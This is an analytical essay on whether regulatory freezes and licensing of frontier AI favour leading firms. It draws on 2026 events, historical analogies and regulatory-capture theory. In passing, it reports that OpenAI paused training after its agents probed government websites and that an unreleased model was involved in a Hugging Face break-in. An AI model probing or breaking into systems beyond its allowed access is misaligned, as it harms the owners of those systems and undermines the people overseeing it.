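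Traffic on OpenRouter moved much less than Z.ai's share price. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculates each company's weekly share of the platform's tokens. Anthropic had 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, 20.7% in the week of its release and 17.6% at the end of June, when GLM-5.2 had 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but the figures also fit other explanations. About half of Anthropic's 3.1-point fall reversed its gain from the week of Fable's release. DeepSeek and Google also lost share over the same fortnight, although nobody had suspended their models. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, while total traffic on the platform grew.

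GLM-5.2 was also new and cheap, and would probably have gained users in June even without the Commerce Department's order. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Gordon noted that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order. Some experts told Chen and Soni of Reuters that the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Poe Zhao, an analyst, told them he expected developers to send it some of their work but not to drop OpenAI or Anthropic immediately.

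Spending data are mixed. Ramp measures the share of its US business customers that pay each AI company any amount. In June, Anthropic's share rose and OpenAI's slipped, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Anthropic gained again in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*), and neither company's share changed much in August (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026)). Vercel and the card company Slash measure shares of spending instead. Anthropic's share fell in June in Vercel's data, while Slash's figures put OpenAI narrowly ahead in June and Anthropic far ahead in July (Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026)).

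| Measure | Company | May | June | July | August | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of businesses that pay the company | Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% | Ramp |
| Share of businesses that pay the company | OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% | Ramp |
| Share of spending through Vercel | Anthropic | 65% | 61% | – | – | Vercel |
| Share of spending through Vercel | OpenAI | 13.3% | 16.1% | – | – | Vercel |
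| Share of AI spending on Slash cards | Anthropic | – | 47.6% | 67.9% | – | Slash |
| Share of AI spending on Slash cards | OpenAI | – | 49.9% | 30.0% | – | Slash |

Ramp's measure could easily miss an eighteen-day loss, because the many businesses that pay both companies could move most of their work from one to the other without changing these percentages. Slash's figures would show that shift, but they are very noisy. Total AI spending on Slash cards fell by about 40% from May to June and then more than doubled in July, partly because a few large companies' bills can swing the total. Vercel's 61% for June was about the same as in April, so May may have been the unusual month.

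Anthropic's sales recovered quickly from any losses in June. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

One reason the suspension did so little harm is that Fable 5 was never a large part of Anthropic's business. In its first month back on sale, it accounted for 11.4% of what a sample of Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. Suppose it would have earned the same share during the suspension, and that customers spent none of that money on Anthropic's other models. Anthropic would then have lost about 7% of one month's sales. The true loss was probably smaller, since most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. (Fable's new safeguards and usage limits may have kept the 11.4% down, although Ramp blames the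 price.)

A stop order would let Anthropic keep its newest model and prevent its rivals from training a better one. That is almost the opposite of its position in June, when it lost its newest model while its rivals could go on training better ones.

### GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's own pause

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, and that officials had to clear each one. OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement permanent. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 20 partners and reported that general release began thirteen days later, on July 9.

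The restriction covered the whole family of models, from Sol, the most capable, to the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the delay held back a price cut as well as a better model. It also gave the approved organizations a two-week head start over their own competitors.

For eight days after July 1, Anthropic could sell its best model to anyone while OpenAI couldn't. By Ramp's count, Anthropic gained more business customers than OpenAI in July, but it had also done so in June, when the positions were reversed. Most customers who wanted GPT-5.6 seem to have waited for it. Schmalbach reports in *OpenAI Added 1M Users in a Day. Fable Is Still in Limbo* that within days of the general release, OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work went from 6 million to 7 million active users in about 24 hours. By late August,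 OpenAI's annualized revenue was up 35% in the quarter to date, and the *Financial Times* credited much of the increase to the new models.

OpenAI said on August 18 that, after the Hugging Face break-in, it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and other reports). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, but smaller runs and tests continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Nolan had reported in July that OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the break-in. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* later reported the company's second training pause in three months, after its agents probed government websites.

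OpenAI's share of business customers rose by 0.09 percentage points in August and Anthropic's by 0.34, so customers hardly reacted. They had little to react to, because GPT-5.6 stayed on sale throughout the pause, and a pause in training hurts sales only when it makes the next model late. Even then, a two-week delay caused by the pause would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

### Television licences, 1948 to 1952

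The television freeze in the United States lasted much longer. At the end of September 1948, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, stopped granting licences for new stations. Existing stations were interfering with one another's signals, and the commission wanted time to work out a better plan for assigning channels. It expected to need about six months but took until April 1952.

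During the FCC's freeze on new television licences, existing stations kept broadcasting, and companies that already had a construction permit could still build. The number of stations rose from about 37 to 108, and nearly all of the new ones were built under permits from before the freeze. Fewer than a million American households had a television in 1949, and more than 15 million had one in 1952, so the number of households per station rose at least fivefold. By the FCC's figures, the television industry lost about $25 million in 1949 and made about $42 million in 1951. Companies that had applied for a licence a few months too late missed this growth, and some cities, such as Denver, had no station until the freeze ended.

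The freeze also affected competition among the four national networks, which supplied programs to local stations and sold advertising on them. Of the 63 areas with television at the end of the freeze, 40 had only one station. Its owner could pick programs from all four networks but had limited airtime. Most owners preferred NBC and CBS, which had the biggest stars and had supplied many of the same owners with radio programs for years. In 1952, advertisers bought roughly $83 million of time on NBC and $69 million on CBS, together about 84% of the four networks' total, compared with $18 million on ABC and $10 million on DuMont.

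DuMont, which made television sets and had no radio network, closed its television network in 1956. ABC survived, helped by money from a 1953 merger with a cinema chain, but did not lead the ratings until the 1970s. The freeze did not stop CBS from passing NBC in advertising sales by 1954. It even helped DuMont in Pittsburgh, where DuMont owned the only commercial station and other networks needed time on it.

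Historians disagree about how much the freeze contributed to the dominance of NBC and CBS. William Boddy, in *Fifties Television* (1990), treats it as one of the policies that secured their position. But network television barely existed before 1948, so there are no earlier market shares to compare, and NBC and CBS would have had their radio stars and affiliates anyway. DuMont also had trouble with the FCC's limit on station ownership, because the commission counted stations owned by Paramount, which owned part of DuMont, toward DuMont's total.

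The channel plan that ended the freeze may have done DuMont more harm than the freeze itself. It gave most cities too few VHF channels to support four networks, and most sets could receive only VHF. Stanley Besen and colleagues made this case in *Misregulating Television* (1984). If they are right, the rules a regulator adopts after a freeze could hurt challengers even if the freeze itself does them little damage.

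### Cigarette commercials

On January 2, 1971, a US law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Every cigarette company had to stop at the same time, so the ban is a rough test of whether rivals can profit when a law ends an expensive contest between them. In 1969, the companies had offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust suits.

Cigarette companies saved money at first. According to the Federal Trade Commission, spending on cigarette advertising and promotion fell 30%, from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. But the companies soon competed through magazines, billboards and promotions instead, and by 1975 they were spending about $491 million. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. AI companies might likewise put the money they saved on training into advertising, discounts and extra computing power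 for their users.

Two economic studies found that the ban helped the companies. *Finessing the Political System* (Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin, 1988) found that tobacco companies' share prices rose more than the wider market would explain as the law took shape. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Woodrow Eckard, 1991) found that after the ban, market shares became more stable, concentration stopped falling, and profit margins rose. This is what one would expect if television had mainly helped smaller and new brands win customers.

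When the ban took cigarette commercials off the air in 1971, most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air for free since 1967 to balance them disappeared too. James Hamilton argued in a 1972 study of cigarette demand that these messages had reduced smoking by more than the commercials increased it. The companies may therefore have gained partly because the messages went off the air. Price controls, which began in August 1971, also make profits in those years harder to interpret.

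The ban also did not preserve the ranking of the leading companies. Philip Morris's share of the American market rose from about 17% in 1970 to about 31% in 1980, mostly because of Marlboro. No large new manufacturer entered during that time, but the same six companies had already dominated the industry for decades before the ban.

### Free permits to pollute

The European Union's carbon market shows how existing companies can profit from permits they get for free. Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the EU have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell these permits. Through 2012, governments gave nearly all of the permits away, mostly based on each company's past emissions, a method economists call grandfathering.

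Power companies charged customers for permits they had received for free. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit to emit one tonne sells for €20. Generating a megawatt-hour uses permits the company could have sold for €18, so it will generate only if the price of electricity covers this as well as the coal. If the price rises by €14 as a result, the company collects the extra €14.

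In *CO2 Cost Pass-through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006), Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen used electricity prices and market models to estimate that companies passed on 60% to 100% of the cost of permits. Estimates from the early years are uncertain because gas prices rose at about the same time, which also made electricity more expensive. But Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant later studied detailed bids in the Spanish electricity market and found that companies there passed on more than 80% on average.

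Stock market evidence supports the same conclusion. In late April 2006, the price of permits fell by about half within days. James Bushnell, Howard Chong and Erin Mansur examined 552 European stocks in *Profiting from Regulation* (2013) and found that share prices in carbon-intensive and electricity-intensive industries also fell, especially for companies that sold mainly within the EU. Investors seem to have expected these companies to lose more from lower product prices than they would save on permits.

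The free permits raised profits without obviously changing market shares. Many governments set some permits aside for newcomers, and owners of nuclear plants and dams gained from higher electricity prices without needing permits. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits at auction.

If a government capped the computing power used for training and gave each AI company a free allowance based on last year's use, it would repeat the EU's early approach to carbon emissions. The leading firms would get the largest allowances. If companies could trade allowances, a new entrant would have to buy them from the firms it hoped to overtake. Those firms might refuse to sell, which is less of a danger in a carbon market with thousands of participants.

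### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made it more expensive to enter a market but did not stop anyone from doing so. Since May 25, 2018, companies have needed a legal basis, such as consent, to handle the personal data of people in the EU, and they risk large fines for violations. Some of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A legal review, for example, costs about as much for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that the law made data about 20% more expensive for European companies on average.

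In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition. They compared which outside companies, or vendors, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. Vendors provide services such as advertising and traffic measurement, and often collect data about a site's visitors.

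In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer technology vendors for visitors in the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors, measured as the sum of their squared market shares, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors and overall concentration were back to about where they had started. It persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have cut back in a panic and relaxed when few fines followed. The study counts how many websites used a vendor, not how much they paid it, so a 17% rise in concentration does not mean that Google's revenue rose by a similar percentage.

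Christian Peukert and colleagues found similar effects when they followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Google gained market share in advertising and analytics, while most vendors lost business. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that about a third left because of the law and that the number of new ones fell by half. Google was also tightening its own rules for the store at the time, which might explain some of the fall.

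The GDPR's effects suggest that large AI firms could gain from licensing rules that apply equally to everyone, at least while customers are unsure which suppliers comply. A business choosing between an established AI company and a startup might reason as the websites did and choose the established company because it has more lawyers.

### How far these cases resemble AI

| Rule | What it stopped | Who could carry on | Who gained | Resemblance to a training freeze |
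|---|---|---|---|---|
| US television freeze, 1948–52 | New station licences | Stations on air and companies with permits | Existing stations, probably NBC and CBS | Fairly close to a stop order, but few cities had room for many channels |
| US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, 1971 | Commercials for all cigarette brands | All companies, in other media | Probably the existing companies | Similar savings for rivals, but training improves the product |
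| Free EU carbon permits, 2005–12 | Emissions beyond a total cap | Companies with permits | Power companies | Closer to a cap on training compute than to a full stop |
| GDPR, from 2018 | Some uses of personal data | Companies that complied | Google and Facebook, mostly for a few months | Closer to licensing, without a ban on entry |

The television freeze is the closest match because it kept new companies out while existing ones continued selling to a fast-growing audience. A stop order would do the same. A ceiling would be more like letting every applicant build a station as powerful as the existing ones, which the FCC did not allow.

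None of these products improved nearly as fast as AI models do. An American television in 1952 showed much the same black-and-white picture as one from 1948, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity doesn't improve at all. In June 2026, Anthropic, Z.ai and OpenAI announced major new models within 17 days of one another. A one-year stop order in AI would probably hold back more improvement than the television freeze did in three and a half years, so the leading firm could gain more from it while it lasted.

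The advantage an AI company gained from a freeze might also fade faster afterwards. DuMont couldn't broadcast in a city without a spare channel, however good its programs were. After an AI freeze, a competitor that still had enough money to train a better model could offer it to customers in most of the world within days.

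## Which AI companies have asked for licensing or a slowdown

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked governments to license them, test their models or help them slow down, much as cigarette companies offered to stop broadcast advertising together. Both leading and trailing companies made these requests. Their lobbying on bills has often been more cautious than their public statements.

### A licensing agency and a six-month pause

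In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. OpenAI had the best model on the market at the time. Altman asked the senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source researchers, so the rule would have applied mainly to OpenAI and a few large rivals. A startup would still have needed a licence to build a competitive model.

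Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licensing nine days later. Companies that were further behind were less keen. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI. Google, which had recently released a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, told the Commerce Department in June that it didn't want a new "Department of AI".

OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules than Altman had supported in his testimony. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials not to classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk, which would have brought heavier obligations. In May 2025, when several rivals had models about as good as OpenAI's, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

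Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, shortly after registering a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model yet, so it would have been free to catch up to that level. Musk announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

### Lobbying on state bills

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of what AI companies would accept in law. The 2024 bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

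OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models, worried about liability for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for amendments limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers adopted many of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI, which then trailed the leading AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

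California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a licence or an audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that already met federal or European standards as complying with California's.

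New York's RAISE Act, sponsored in the state assembly by Alex Bores, started out stricter. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later listed RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped pass.

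Companies and their executives also spent money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws and chose Bores as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

### Amodei's terms in June 2026

Amodei wrote in the June essay that transparency laws like these were no longer enough. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government had authorized and inspected.

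These measures would not stop a company from training. A leader could pull further ahead if its models passed the tests, while a follower whose model failed would have paid for training and have nothing to sell. Amodei said governments might need harsher measures, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he did not ask for them yet.

The proposals by Anthropic's CEO went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Anthropic was doing very well at the time, having passed OpenAI in business customers two months earlier in Ramp's data.

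### Google's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was in a weaker position when he made his proposal in July. Google had announced its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in May but still hadn't released it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model wasn't yet doing well enough on some coding tests.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, labs would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The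 regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if it judged one necessary.

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated benchmarks, while Amodei would use the amount of computing power used in training. If the required scores rise along with the best models, a company that stays six months behind might never reach them and would remain exempt. A fixed compute threshold would cover the same company as soon as it trained a large enough model. Hassabis's plan would give developers of open-weight and foreign models no special treatment, but startups and universities with weaker models wouldn't have to take part.

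Executives at rival companies liked Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, that Altman called it "thoughtful", and that Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes licensing but preferred the proposal to direct government regulation. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

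Altman's plan called for an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three plans required outside testing. It also pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, while startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

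### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement on pacing came from employees, so it did not commit any company. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A little under half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduced a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

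Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Senior people at firms behind them in AI development also signed, including the chief scientists of Meta (Shengjia Zhao) and two new entrants, Thinking Machines (John Schulman) and Inherent (Edward Hughes). Mowshowitz thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, so people with different views could easily sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An OpenAI colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed stopping.

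### The September essay and the replies

On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing, which set out three steps that would bind Anthropic to very different degrees.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also wanted governments to require this of other frontier companies. The evaluators could embarrass Anthropic, but under the essay's plan they could not stop a training run, so the commitment put little of the company's market position at risk.

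In the second step, which could cost more, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that this would need government help, partly because antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the antitrust problem in June. In the third step, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify it. Anthropic has since added its voluntary 14-day wait, and in November Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on self-improvement.

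Within hours, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would take in independent evaluators too. Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), and did not commit his company to anything. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hassabis also agreed. President Trump rejected the idea within two days. Grech noted that by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in defense of the idea.

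The four men were in different competitive positions. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to go public. OpenAI, which had just released GPT-6 Astra, was level or close behind, and Musk's company was far behind.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A month after the essay, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court,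 and no other agency could suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would examine the labs and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The evaluators would have to register with the government but would need no licence, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought Anthropic's version much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

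Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the proposals the company had been promoting since June. But the terms had changed. In June, Amodei wanted the government to authorize and inspect any private testers, and the essay didn't say that officials would need a judge's permission to block a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also have overridden the three state laws that Amodei had credited Anthropic with helping to pass. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions better than FRONTIER's, including those on security and automated AI research.

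Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered its two newest models off the market without asking a judge. A law like the draft would probably have made such orders much harder to issue. It would also have protected Anthropic's competitors from them, and new entrants could afford cheap audits more easily than strict ones. So the draft, the bill that angered safety advocates most, would have done less to keep challengers out than Amodei's original proposal.

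After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### OpenAI's audits and other companies' objections

In September, Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the company's lack of such a policy "the big issue" and said other companies lacked one too. Bores isn't a neutral source, since a committee backed by OpenAI's president had campaigned against him, but his accusation fits OpenAI's record on SB 1047 and SB 53. Altman promised to bring in evaluators a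 few days later, but OpenAI could withdraw that promise. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

The most consistent opponents of strict rules on frontier models have businesses that those rules would threaten. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who trains models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would have to pay for compliance. Meta relied on open weights when it opposed SB 1047, and the companies that signed the open-weight letter in July 2026 had similar interests. Google also opposed SB 1047, although it kept its best models closed.

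### Who asked for what

| Company and date | Market position at the time | Request | Would it bind the company itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Leader | An agency to license powerful models | Yes |
| xAI (Musk), March 2023 | New entrant without a model | A six-month pause above GPT-4's level | Not until it had matched GPT-4 |
| xAI (Musk), August 2024 | Follower | Passage of SB 1047 | Yes, for its largest models |
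| Anthropic, September 2025 | Frontier model, but much smaller than OpenAI | Passage of SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Leading firm | Compulsory testing and power to block releases | Yes |
| Google, July 2026 | Large, but late with its flagship model | A standards body, voluntary at first | Only by choice until the tests became compulsory |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | Leading firms | Tools for a later slowdown | No |
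| Anthropic, September 2026 | Leading firm, about to list its shares | Evaluators now, coordinated limits later | Evaluators by its own promise, limits only if others joined |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Leading firm | Pacing and independent evaluators | Evaluators by its own promise |
| SpaceXAI (Musk), September 2026 | Follower | Agreement with Amodei | No commitment |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Leading firm, about to list its shares | A federal testing law | Yes, but only a court could block its models |

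None of these companies asked for a stop order. Anthropic came closest in June, when it suggested a pause that several leading labs would all have to join. Most of the other requests concerned testing and release, and a leading company could comply with those without giving up its lead.

A company's market rank doesn't reliably predict its position on licensing or a slowdown. Musk was behind each time he supported restraint, and Google proposed its standards body during a bad summer for the company. Both could have gained if the leaders had slowed down more than they did. But Google was also behind when it rejected a new agency in 2023, and so was Meta when it fought SB 1047. The leading firms also disagreed with each other. Anthropic backed SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied against it.

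## The regulatory-capture objection and the replies to it

When an AI company asks for licensing or a slowdown, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Some of these critics want governments to leave AI alone, while others want stricter regulation with less advice from the companies. Both groups draw on a theory that economists developed by studying older industries such as airlines, trucking and oil.

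### Why a company might welcome regulation

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.) Stigler thought that an industry with political power would usually ask for protection from new competitors rather than for cash. If the government had paid oil refiners a subsidy, new refiners would have opened to claim a share of it. Limits on oil imports avoided that problem for the refiners, but by Stigler's figures they cost Americans at least $5 billion a year.

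He found similar protection in other industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since Congress created it in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

The biggest firms don't always gain the most from regulation, though. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. AI startups and open-weight developers might likewise win exemptions from a freeze.

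Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), added that a rule often has two different groups of supporters. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down legal competitors. The bootleggers would have profited whether or not Sunday drinking did harm, so their support is not evidence either way. The R Street Institute has applied the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The leading AI firms would presumably be the bootleggers, but the analogy is imperfect because a company like Anthropic employs many people who both worry about AI and stand to profit from it.

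A leader can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, imagined a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. If a rule makes it more expensive for the rivals to serve customers, they sell less and the market price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its own sales constant, it gains when

k × (rise in rivals' cost per customer) > (rise in the leader's cost per customer)

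Here k is the share of the rivals' extra cost that ends up in the market price. It depends on the leader's market share (m), how strongly customers react to price (d) and how strongly the rivals' output reacts to price (r):

k = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + d)

Suppose the leader has half the market, and a 1% price increase reduces total sales by 1% and leads the rivals to offer 2% more. Then k is one half, so a testing rule that costs the rivals $4 a customer raises the price by $2. The leader makes $1 more on each customer if the rule costs it $1 a customer, and $1 less if the rule costs it $3.

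Many of the costs of an AI licence wouldn't depend on how many customers a firm has. A $20 million testing bill would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that makes $40 million a year. Salop and Scheffman noted that higher average costs can make some small firms leave a market and discourage others from entering. They also warned that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. An order to stop training would exclude new entrants no matter how much they could spend.

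### Why AI regulators would depend on AI companies

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms have most of the resources. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, distinguishes two gaps in a regulator's knowledge. An agency may be unable to hire enough experts because companies pay more, and even good experts at an agency won't know how each company tunes its models or how customers use them.

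For example, a regulator setting a ceiling at the level of the best existing model would need to know how good the companies' unreleased models were. It would have to ask the companies or send inspectors who could assess the models.

Dickinson argues that companies asked for advice tend to recommend standards close to their own practices, which competitors that work differently may struggle to meet. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that favored the industry, and in its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson opposes most laws written for particular technologies, so he isn't neutral. But he concedes that the law gave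 users meaningful new rights, and he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, since legislators needed advice and the people who knew the most had an interest in the result.

Something similar has happened with AI testing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that companies such as Scale AI helped set many testing standards at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes.

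### The argument against a freeze

Critics of a freeze often attack the motives of the AI companies that support it. A better version of their argument works even if everyone involved is honest:

1. A freeze needs detailed definitions and exemptions.
2. The leading firms will help write them, because the government needs their knowledge.
3. The finished rule will shield those firms from their rivals.
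4. The harm from this protection will outweigh whatever the freeze does for safety.

If all four premises are true, governments shouldn't impose a freeze. Most critics argue for the first three and say little about the fourth.

*Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, by Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, comes close to making the full argument. Senator Sanders had proposed that the United States and China agree on an international pause. Mittal complained that Sanders didn't specify whether companies would have to stop training new models, improving old ones or both. The government would have to define the banned activity, measure dangerous capabilities and decide who deserved an exception, which amounts to a permit system. The largest companies would help with the definitions and could easily afford the lawyers.

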